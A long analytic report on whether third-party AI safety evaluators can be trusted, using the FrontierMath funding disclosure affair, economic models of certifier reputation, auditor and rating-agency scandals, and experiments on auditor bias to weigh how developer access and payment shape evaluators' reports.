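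Judgements about rare catastrophes are even harder to test, because what happens may never show whether they were right. The two models in the earlier example have a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would take about 121 years without a catastrophe to produce a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the safer model, which is as much evidence as one reassuring test provides in the invented example. Even the more dangerous model would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and most models aren't used for that long.

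If a catastrophe happened, it would be evidence for a risk estimate of 1 in 100 over one of 1 in 1,000, because it would be ten times as probable under the higher estimate. But an evaluator that had given the lower estimate could still say it had been unlucky, and it might be right.

Readers can test some of the reasons behind a judgement that a model is safe. If the reason is that the model can't carry out a long plan, anyone who gets it to do so will have refuted that claim. It is therefore useful for evaluators to say what evidence would change their minds. In 2025, METR found it unclear which of Anthropic's arguments were critical and asked the company to name such evidence.

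### The FrontierMath case

In the best-documented case of an evaluator keeping quiet about a developer's role, people were misled about the test, but the result was not false. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI owned those problems and had access to most of the solutions, while people believed the test was private and that no AI company could study it.

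Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on December 20. That day Epoch added a line to the benchmark's paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but the line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

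OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. The contractor had noticed the new acknowledgement and had heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeated the post's claim that the more than 60 contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians' non-disclosure agreements covered the problems, so the contractor could write about the funding without revealing any mathematics.

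Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later acknowledged in a statement that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told some of them this, but not systematically.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a separate set OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing that set. Epoch's statement then described 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Within a few days, Epoch and its staff had given three somewhat different accounts of the safeguard.

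None of this shows that OpenAI's 25% was false. Glazer thought the score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, which outsiders could not check. A commenter who accepted his statement added that OpenAI had probably not had the problems long enough to make much use of them. In March 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that scores on the separate set did not seem to be public yet.

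Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. Its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, opens with a note that Google paid for the work and Epoch kept editorial control. These changes deal with disclosure, but OpenAI still owned the problems it had commissioned, including the 50 whose solutions it could not see.

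Epoch lost some trust, at least among the people who followed the affair. One LessWrong commenter did not object to OpenAI's money or access but wrote that concealing them would make people stop trusting Epoch. It is hard to find any financial loss, though Epoch might have raised even more without the affair. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, of $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 (three months after the apology) and $22.7 million in October 2026. OpenAI also hired Epoch for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026.

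A more serious flaw in the scores, unrelated to OpenAI's role, came from errors in the math problems themselves. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch had written that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively assumed 10%. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. That June, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. Outside mathematicians could not find the mistakes because the problems were private, which also kept AI models from learning the answers.

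## When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

The FrontierMath affair cost Epoch some readers' trust but no funding that anyone can point to. Defenders of vetted reports expect exposure to cost an evaluator much more than that, and think the prospect keeps evaluators honest. Whether it does depends on how much an evaluator would gain by shading a report, meaning making it more reassuring than the evidence warrants. An evaluator that cares only about its own interests will stay honest if:

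chance of being caught × value of the reputation lost ≥ gain from shading

Suppose an evaluator would gain 2 by shading a report and lose a reputation worth 50 if caught, measured in the same units. The risk to its reputation deters shading only if the chance of being caught is at least 2/50, or 4%. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, and shading leaves the evaluator 1.5 ahead on average. Its reputation would have to be worth 200 to deter it at 1%.

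An evaluator can gain continued access, rather than money, by softening a report. If the evaluator valued its access at 10 and a harsh report had a one-in-five chance of ending it, softening the report enough to remove that risk would be worth 2.

The evaluator may also lose only part of its reputation. If a quarter of the people who relied on it stopped doing so, it would lose 12.5, and the chance of being caught would have to reach 16% to deter shading. Honest evaluators also sometimes get blamed for problems they missed. If an honest evaluator had a 3% chance of losing its reputation and a dishonest one had a 5% chance, shading would add only 2 percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of 1, which is less than the gain.

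An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to each sentence of a report. If a false benchmark score has a 30% chance of being exposed, the expected loss is 15, enough to deter most temptations. Softer wording in the summary might have a 1% chance of being exposed and an expected loss of 0.5. A purely self-interested evaluator would therefore report its numbers accurately but yield to the developer on wording. Readers least need protection on findings they can check themselves, yet those are the findings where reputation would protect them best.

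### Why an evaluator needs something to lose

Economists first worked out this condition for ordinary products. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined customers who learn a product's quality by using it and tell one another about it at no cost. A firm that cheats one of these customers loses all of them by the next period.

The threat of losing customers doesn't guarantee honesty. If competition drives the price down to the cost of production, an honest firm makes no extra profit and loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will cheat. Customers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality. They can get better quality by paying more than it costs to produce, because the firm then has future profits to protect. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the firm will stay honest as long as cheating for one period would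 earn less than 21 times an honest period's profit. Klein and Leffler note that Adam Smith had a similar idea in 1776, when he attributed the high wages of goldsmiths to the precious metals that people entrusted to them.

The customers Klein and Leffler describe know more than most readers of AI safety reports, who may never find out whether a reassuring judgement was right. Those customers also know which firm let them down. Klein and Leffler point out that if they didn't, the damage to reputation would spread across the whole industry and each firm would have less reason to be careful. The same could happen with AI evaluators if the public thought of them as a group and didn't remember which one had written a misleading report.

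*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) applied this reasoning to certifiers. In the model, a new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The certifier can test the product for a fee or accept a bribe to certify it as perfect. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, and they never again trust a certifier they have caught lying.

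Suppose the fee is 0.25 and testing costs the certifier nothing. Sellers will pay for an honest certificate only if their product's quality is at least 0.5, so the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average. A seller with a poor product would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, six times as much. The certifier will refuse the bribe only if its future business is worth at least six periods' average profit today. If it had to share that business equally with a rival, its future profits would halve, and the business would have to be worth at least twelve periods of the smaller profit.

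Strausz concludes that honest certification is easier to sustain when fees are high and one certifier does all the certifying. An outside certifier that takes a bribe risks losing the future business of many sellers, but can collect a bribe from only one at a time, which also helps explain why sellers use outside certifiers instead of building their own reputations.

Bribes in the model may be worth less to the certifier than they cost the seller, as favours usually are. If the certifier valued the bribe of 0.75 at a fifth of that, 1.2 periods' worth of future profit would be enough to make it refuse. An AI evaluator that takes no payment is in a somewhat similar position, since a developer can offer it goodwill and access but not cash.

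A certifier can also cheat by doing less work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz attributes the unreliable testing mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs. An evaluator that skimps on a test might likewise miss a danger that no one asked it to overlook.

In Strausz's model, buyers always discover the truth. Mahmoud Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared ratings that can never be verified with ratings that might be. If verification is impossible, a rating agency has no lasting reason to reveal what it knows, but any chance of verification, however small, is enough to make a sufficiently patient agency fully honest. The condition at the start of this section gives the same result. If the chance of being caught is zero, no reputation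 is valuable enough to deter shading, but if the chance is one in a thousand, a reputation worth 2,000 is enough.

Elamin uses this difference to explain why rating agencies did well with bonds but failed with structured finance, such as securities built from bundles of mortgages. An evaluator's judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely is nearly impossible to verify.

An evaluator's patience matters because a reputation earns money over many years. A reputation that brings in 5 a year indefinitely is worth 50 at an interest rate of 10%. But an evaluator that expected a government agency to take over its work in three years would value it at no more than 15. The chance of exposure would then have to be at least 13% to deter shading.

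The source of an evaluator's income also matters. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested the rating agencies' claim that they had too much to lose by being lax. In their model, the claim holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating it can. Presumably this is because investors who already trust an agency will believe an inflated rating, and more strictness would earn it little additional trust.

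Mathis and colleagues found some support for this. Other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA, the top grade, rose over the eight years studied. That fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as the agencies using poor models.

The value of a reputation can also change while an evaluator's character stays the same. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, lists fees, the likelihood of defaults, competition for analysts and expectations about the future among the things that affect how much a rating agency's reputation is worth. An agency's long record of honesty is therefore weaker evidence that it is honest now if it built that record when it had less to gain from leniency.

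### Looking strict to readers and lenient to developers

So far we have assumed that an evaluator has only one reputation, which exposure damages. But developers also form opinions of evaluators, and may prefer a lenient one. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models a rating agency that wants investors to think it credible and issuers, the companies whose securities it rates, to think it lenient. In markets with few issuers, the agency may inflate ratings to build both reputations. An issuer who knows that its security is bad learns from a good rating that the agency is lenient, while investors don't yet know that the security is bad.

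*An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation* (Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues, 2017) tested a related idea with 86 students, who played in fixed pairs for 20 rounds. In each round, one player had a product that was equally likely to be good or bad. Without knowing which it was, that player decided whether to ask the other for a rating. The rater saw the true quality and could lie about it. The player with the product earned 160 for a good rating, 20 for a bad one and 95 for not asking.

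The rater earned 100 for a truthful rating and only 10 if nobody asked for one. Each lie cost the rater 10 in some sessions and 50 in others, so lying always reduced the rater's earnings for that round. Yet when the product was bad, raters told the truth only 43% of the time if the penalty was low and 54% if it was high, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

The raters were protecting future business. Being asked for a rating was worth 90 more to them than being ignored, so a lie that cost 50 still left them better off if it won one request that an honest bad rating would have lost. Players who had received a false good rating were more likely to ask again. In the last round, with no future business to win, raters lied much less about bad products.

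In this experiment the player with the product couldn't block a bad rating or make payment depend on a good one. Evaluators might therefore be lenient toward a developer that gives up its veto and pays them nothing, as long as it decides whether to invite them back. But the experiment probably made lying easier than it would be in an AI evaluation, because a false rating couldn't hurt any player and the instructions didn't mention ratings or issuers.

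A certifier may even want to avoid seeming too accurate. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that earns most when it attracts sellers of both good and bad products. Sellers of good products want a precise certifier, while sellers of bad ones want a certifier that buyers trust but that might miss their products' faults. If people think the certifier careless, it works harder to become more accurate, but if its reputation for accuracy grows too strong, it deliberately becomes less precise to avoid losing the sellers of bad products. This happens even though it gets the same fee whatever it finds.

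Former executives of the rating agency Moody's described both pressures. Thomas McGuire said that "preserving our track record" drove the agency, while Mark Froeba recalled a strategy of replacing a culture of getting the rating right with a "business-friendly" one.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, competition makes certifiers more accurate if each seller can use only one, because sellers with good products choose the most accurate certifier. Competition reduces accuracy if sellers can use several, because certifiers can then share clients and don't have to compete for them. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors resemble the second case. The comparison is loose, though, because the model assumes that certifiers want as many clients as possible, and an evaluator funded by donations has less reason to want that.

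### What exposure has cost auditors

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, provide some of the best evidence of what happens to a certifier after a scandal. This evidence is hard to interpret in the United States, where clients may leave a disgraced auditor because they doubt its work or because lawsuits could leave it with too little money to compensate investors if something else goes wrong. Researchers have therefore studied scandals in Germany, where the law capped the damages auditors could owe, and Japan, where investors could hardly sue them.

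The German case involved ComROAD, a small maker of navigation systems. According to Accountancy Age's *KPMG dragged into German fraud* (2002), a Hong Kong company that accounted for 63% to 97% of ComROAD's revenue from 1998 to 2000 apparently didn't exist. KPMG, the auditor, withdrew its opinions on all three years' accounts and resigned.

*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examined the share prices of KPMG's German clients around the main events of the scandal. After allowing for market movements, the shares lost 3%, and companies likely to need high-quality audits lost more. More clients dropped KPMG that year than before, mostly small and recently listed companies like ComROAD. Investors clearly cared about the auditor's reputation. But the clients' shareholders bore the 3% loss, and losing some small clients is a mild penalty for a firm of KPMG's size.

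The Japanese firm ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), suffered far more. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, and ChuoAoyama's auditors admitted in court that they had been complicit. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered the firm to stop most of its audit work for two months. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave.

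Skinner and Srinivasan also checked whether clients were simply following their audit partners to new firms. None of the partners who had signed the departing clients' accounts signed them after the switch, which suggests that the clients left over the quality of the firm's work. The effect on the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients was statistically significant but small, though Skinner and Srinivasan caution that it is hard to measure because the bad news came out over a long period. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, also found significant falls in these clients' share prices, and smaller falls among clients of other large auditors. The scandal had apparently damaged rival auditors too, as Klein and Leffler would expect if investors couldn't tell good auditors from bad.

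The ChuoAoyama case is probably the strongest evidence that a certifier's reputation matters when lawsuits don't, but the penalty was slow and incomplete. ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had already been implicated in three other accounting frauds since 1997. Kanebo revealed its fraud in 2004, but the clients left only in 2006, after the regulator stepped in. About 50 of those that didn't return went to a new firm that PwC had set up in Japan. Most of ChuoAoyama's other clients came back after the suspension. The firm, by then renamed Misuzu, closed only after irregularities emerged at yet another client in December 2006.

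Clients who distrust an auditor may still stay because a new one would have to learn their business. But an auditor can lose clients over a scandal even if it hasn't approved false accounts. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues found signs that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after a 2017 scandal over information leaked from the American audit regulator.

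The collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, is the most famous case of an exposed certifier, but it is hard to interpret. Strausz says it matches the model, in which the public stops trusting a certifier as soon as it catches the certifier in one lie. Skinner and Srinivasan's account of the firm's last years doesn't fit that model well. Problems with Andersen's audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona had emerged before Enron, and the American securities regulator had fined the firm $7 million over Waste Management as part of a settlement that was unprecedented at the time. Andersen began losing clients in 2000, before Enron's problems came to light, but it stayed in business until prosecutors charged it over Enron.

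Andersen's clients had good reason to leave a firm facing criminal charges and probable closure, whatever they thought of its audits. Some may also have worried that it couldn't pay future claims. It is therefore hard to say how much of the firm's collapse was due to its reputation. Skinner and Srinivasan say most earlier research gives mixed support at best to the idea that reputation makes auditors do good work.

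### Why the rating agencies survived

The rating agencies made much larger mistakes and kept their business. Mortgage securities with high ratings defaulted in huge numbers during the financial crisis that began in 2007, and the official American inquiry called the three main agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch remained the leading agencies even though there was little doubt about what had happened or who had issued the ratings.

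One likely reason is that financial rules had made ratings necessary. Bouvard and Levy note, for example, that international banking rules let banks use ratings from approved agencies to calculate how much capital they must hold. An investor who no longer believed a rating might still need it, so the agencies could lose much of their credibility without losing much of their income. The US Justice Department didn't sue S&P over its mortgage ratings until February 2013, years after the securities had failed.

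Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and Credit Ratings* studies how S&P tried to recover from a different setback. A procedural mistake had shut S&P out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Most of these securities have ratings from several agencies, so the paper compares S&P's standards with its competitors'. S&P became more lenient relative to the others, and issuers began to hire it for more deals, though it didn't fully recover. The setback gave S&P a reason to be less strict, the opposite of what people who think reputation keeps evaluators honest would hope for, though it wasn't a punishment for inflated ratings.

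Some economists still think that reputation keeps raters honest. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, and information gets distorted because buyers don't have to disclose the ratings they pay for. If AI evaluation works the same way, a report that the developer has reviewed may be honest, and the main danger is that developers block other reports.

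The auditors and the rating agencies had different kinds of clients. A company with honest accounts wants investors to believe its auditor, so it has a reason to drop an auditor they distrust. An issuer with a poor product mainly wants a high rating. AI developers have some of both motives, since a report from an evaluator nobody trusts would do little to reassure the public, but a trusted evaluator might find something alarming.

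### What AI evaluators stand to lose

Frenkel's model predicts the most leniency when there are few issuers, and very few companies build frontier AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluation currently depends on "the goodwill of a small group" of these companies. If an evaluator worked with four developers, losing one would remove a quarter of its access, and nobody else could give it that company's unreleased models.

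A developer that reviews drafts also knows much more than readers do about an evaluator's leniency, because it sees what the evaluator first wrote and what the evaluator agreed to change. The developer can react to every harsh draft, while readers can punish an evaluator for softening its findings only if they find out. In the example at the start of this section, a 20% chance of losing access outweighed a 1% chance of losing a reputation worth five times as much as that access.

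There are also few evaluators who can do this work. In Strausz's model, that helps keep them honest because each has more future business to lose. But if only two organisations could test an AI system within the few weeks available, a government or developer might well go back to one that had misled people before. An exposed evaluator would then lose much less than Strausz's model assumes, just as the rating agencies lost less than their critics expected.

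Larger firms are now entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture earns most of its money from other work, so by Mathis and colleagues' reasoning it should have more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from one lenient report. But other income helps keep an evaluator honest only if the developer can't take it away. Strausz mentions allegations that the auditor Andersen received lucrative additional work from Enron in return for favourable audits.

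The United States responded to Enron with a law that separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warned that this could backfire, because auditors would have less future income to protect by staying honest. The warning makes sense if an auditor would lose its consulting work only after being caught in dishonesty. If the client could also withdraw that work in response to a harsh audit, the same income would be a reason to be lenient.

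Governments are becoming a second audience for AI evaluators, and they may value strictness more than developers do. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers don't have to use them. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. Evaluators who want this work now have more to lose if somebody exposes a misleading report. But once the law requires audits, developers will need them even from auditors the public distrusts, and a similar need protected the rating agencies.

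An evaluator's reputation also matters to its donors. Those who fund it because they worry about AI risk have no obvious reason to want reassuring reports, and they can stop giving if they lose confidence in it. That makes a reputation for strictness more valuable to an evaluator like METR than to a rating agency paid by issuers. But donors usually can't see confidential drafts either, so they can react only to misconduct that becomes public. They may also want the evaluator to keep its access to developers, since without it the evaluator can't do much of the work they fund.

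These calculations leave out conscience. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which is a poor description of many researchers. Suppose the evaluator's staff in the example would dislike misleading the public as much as a loss of 1.5. Adding the expected loss of 0.5 from a 1% chance of exposure brings the total to 2, just enough to stop them from shading the report. Concern for scientific standing has a similar effect if colleagues inside the organisation would know what had happened and think less of whoever agreed to it.

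This may be the best reason to trust some current evaluators. A purely self-interested evaluator would have had little reason to admit, as METR did, that it left out unflattering claims and worried about companies' reactions. But readers can't observe an organisation's conscience, and it can change as staff leave. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's point about competition for analysts also applies, because AI developers hire from the same small group of experts. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a personal reason to seem reasonable to it, even if their current employer has none.

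Caring about one's reputation also isn't the same as caring about accuracy, as a VoxEU column on rating agencies argues. A rare catastrophe probably won't happen in any given year, so an evaluator that correctly warns of the risk will usually look alarmist, and one that wrongly calls the same model safe will usually look right.

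## What happens when the inspected party pays for or chooses its inspector

A certifier can protect its reputation by never publishing anything false and still tell buyers almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most this way.

### Why a vague certificate can be so profitable

In Strausz's example, where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest certifier can earn up to 0.125 per seller on average by revealing each product's exact quality. Suppose it instead gives an identical certificate to every seller who pays. If all sellers pay, buyers value a certified product at the average, 0.5. Buyers may assume that a product without a certificate is worth nothing, in which case every seller gains 0.5 from the certificate and the certifier can charge nearly that much. It then earns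 almost four times as much as it would by revealing exact quality, and buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate.

Sellers of excellent products would prefer a detailed certificate, but they pay for the vague one because their products would look worthless without it. Sellers of poor products pay because buyers can't use the certificate to tell their products from better ones. In Lizzeri's general result, the certifier reveals only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

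The result depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified products, since otherwise nobody would pay for the certificate. It also assumes that product quality is fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to improve quality unless the certificate reveals something about it. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose the quality of their products. The certifier then raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe it directly. This model fits AI developers better because they choose how much to spend on safety.

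Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Suppose a rival offers to reveal exact quality for a small fee. A seller with a perfect product would switch and keep nearly 1, instead of almost nothing after paying for the vague certificate. The next best sellers would then follow, as in Grossman's apple example.

An evaluator that charges nothing has no fee to maximise, and a vague certificate isn't always a sign of greed. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically publish only whether a product passed. But a developer can benefit from a vague certificate even if the evaluator never meant to issue one. If readers distrust untested models, a statement that outside experts tested a new model will reassure them even if it reveals nothing about the results.

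### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most direct evidence on inspectors chosen and paid by those they inspect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required plants there with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

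The court's safeguards allowed the regulator to revoke an auditor's licence for false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

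*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system, assigned auditors at random to the other 233, and paid those auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

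Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted in both groups:

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
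| Excess of auditors' "compliant" readings over colleges', all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

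Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on an evaluator's good character.

Plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more honest reports. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of this fall came from a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits barely rose.

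The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who still needed plants to hire them would gain from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody checked some of their readings. Without the checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

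### Bond ratings, car inspections and privacy seals

Charging the inspected party seems to have had a much milder effect on bond ratings. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change in 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, then rose until they no longer differed. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

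A more favourable rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after rating agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Issuers that pay may also be more willing to share information, so payment could bring both better evidence and more pressure on the agency. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when a developer gives them access.

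The pressure can also come from competition for customers. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. A garage that passes a dirty car may keep the car's owner as a repair customer for years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

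Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. New garages responded more than established ones, and garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less. Bennett and colleagues couldn't assign competitors to garages at random, but they show that differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the pattern.

Competition made Lizzeri's certifiers more informative and New York's garages less so, probably because their customers wanted different things. Lizzeri's sellers have to convince buyers who care about quality, but a driver only needs the car to pass. A developer that wants an evaluation to persuade sceptical customers is more like Lizzeri's sellers, while one that only needs to meet a legal requirement is more like the driver. Adding evaluators could therefore help in the first case and do harm in the second.

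The harm isn't inevitable. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. AI evaluators already specialise to some extent, and many of their staff presumably feel more strongly about AI risk than mechanics do about vehicle emissions.

Lenient certifiers may also attract less trustworthy customers. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. TRUSTe charged the sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own descriptions of their practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular sites with and without the seal, using automated tests for spam, unwanted software and similar problems. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared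 with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 without it.

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The seal therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site less. BBBOnLine, which ran a rival seal, checked applicants more strictly, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That was a lower rate than among sites without its seal, but the difference could have been due to chance. BBBOnLine attracted few sites and later closed this seal to new applicants.

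TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman's data included behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending huge numbers of emails, so some sites may have failed the tests without breaking the rules. Edelman argued that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of the firm that ran the tests.

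The earlier calculations about AI models in this report assumed that safe and unsafe models were equally likely to be tested. If developers of unsafe models were more eager to hire a lenient evaluator, even a reassuring report from that evaluator might count against a model. The companies that invite METR show little sign of this, since METR has publicly criticised several of them. But it could happen if a cheaper, less demanding evaluator entered the market. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe as a warning for anyone who plans to certify AI agents, and suggests overseeing the certifiers.

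### Bias without bad intent

Gujarat's auditors must have known they were making up figures, but auditors can also favour a client without realising it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that found this unconscious bias.

In the first, 139 professional auditors judged five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the company's role approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor's. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.037). Nobody paid them for a favourable answer or asked them to justify one. They were probably also alert to bias, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and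 bias".

The second experiment divided 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, though neither group had any reason to favour its clients in these estimates.

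The researchers also varied how the advisers earned money. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and others the chance of future business from the client. This made no detectable difference to the private estimates. With only 56 advisers in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, but the bias appeared even without payment for a favourable answer.

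Advisers knew that their role might have influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction", in which professionals don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

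An evaluator's sincere statement that a developer did not influence its conclusions is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison has limits, because the advisers began by taking a client's side, while an AI evaluator usually sees its job as informing the public, so it is closer to the auditors who worked for the investor. It may become more like the advisers when it spends weeks inside a company, helps its staff solve a problem and then has to judge how well they did.

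A third experiment tested whether closer contact increased the bias. All the advisers received a fixed fee, but some never met their clients while others chatted with them first. Those who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). This is at most a weak argument for keeping evaluators at a distance, where they would learn much less from developers' staff.

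### Whether access works like a fee

AI evaluators differ in how they pay for their work. METR, which relies on donations and free use of developers' models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help somebody cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses which assessments were paid for, and no payment depends on the results.

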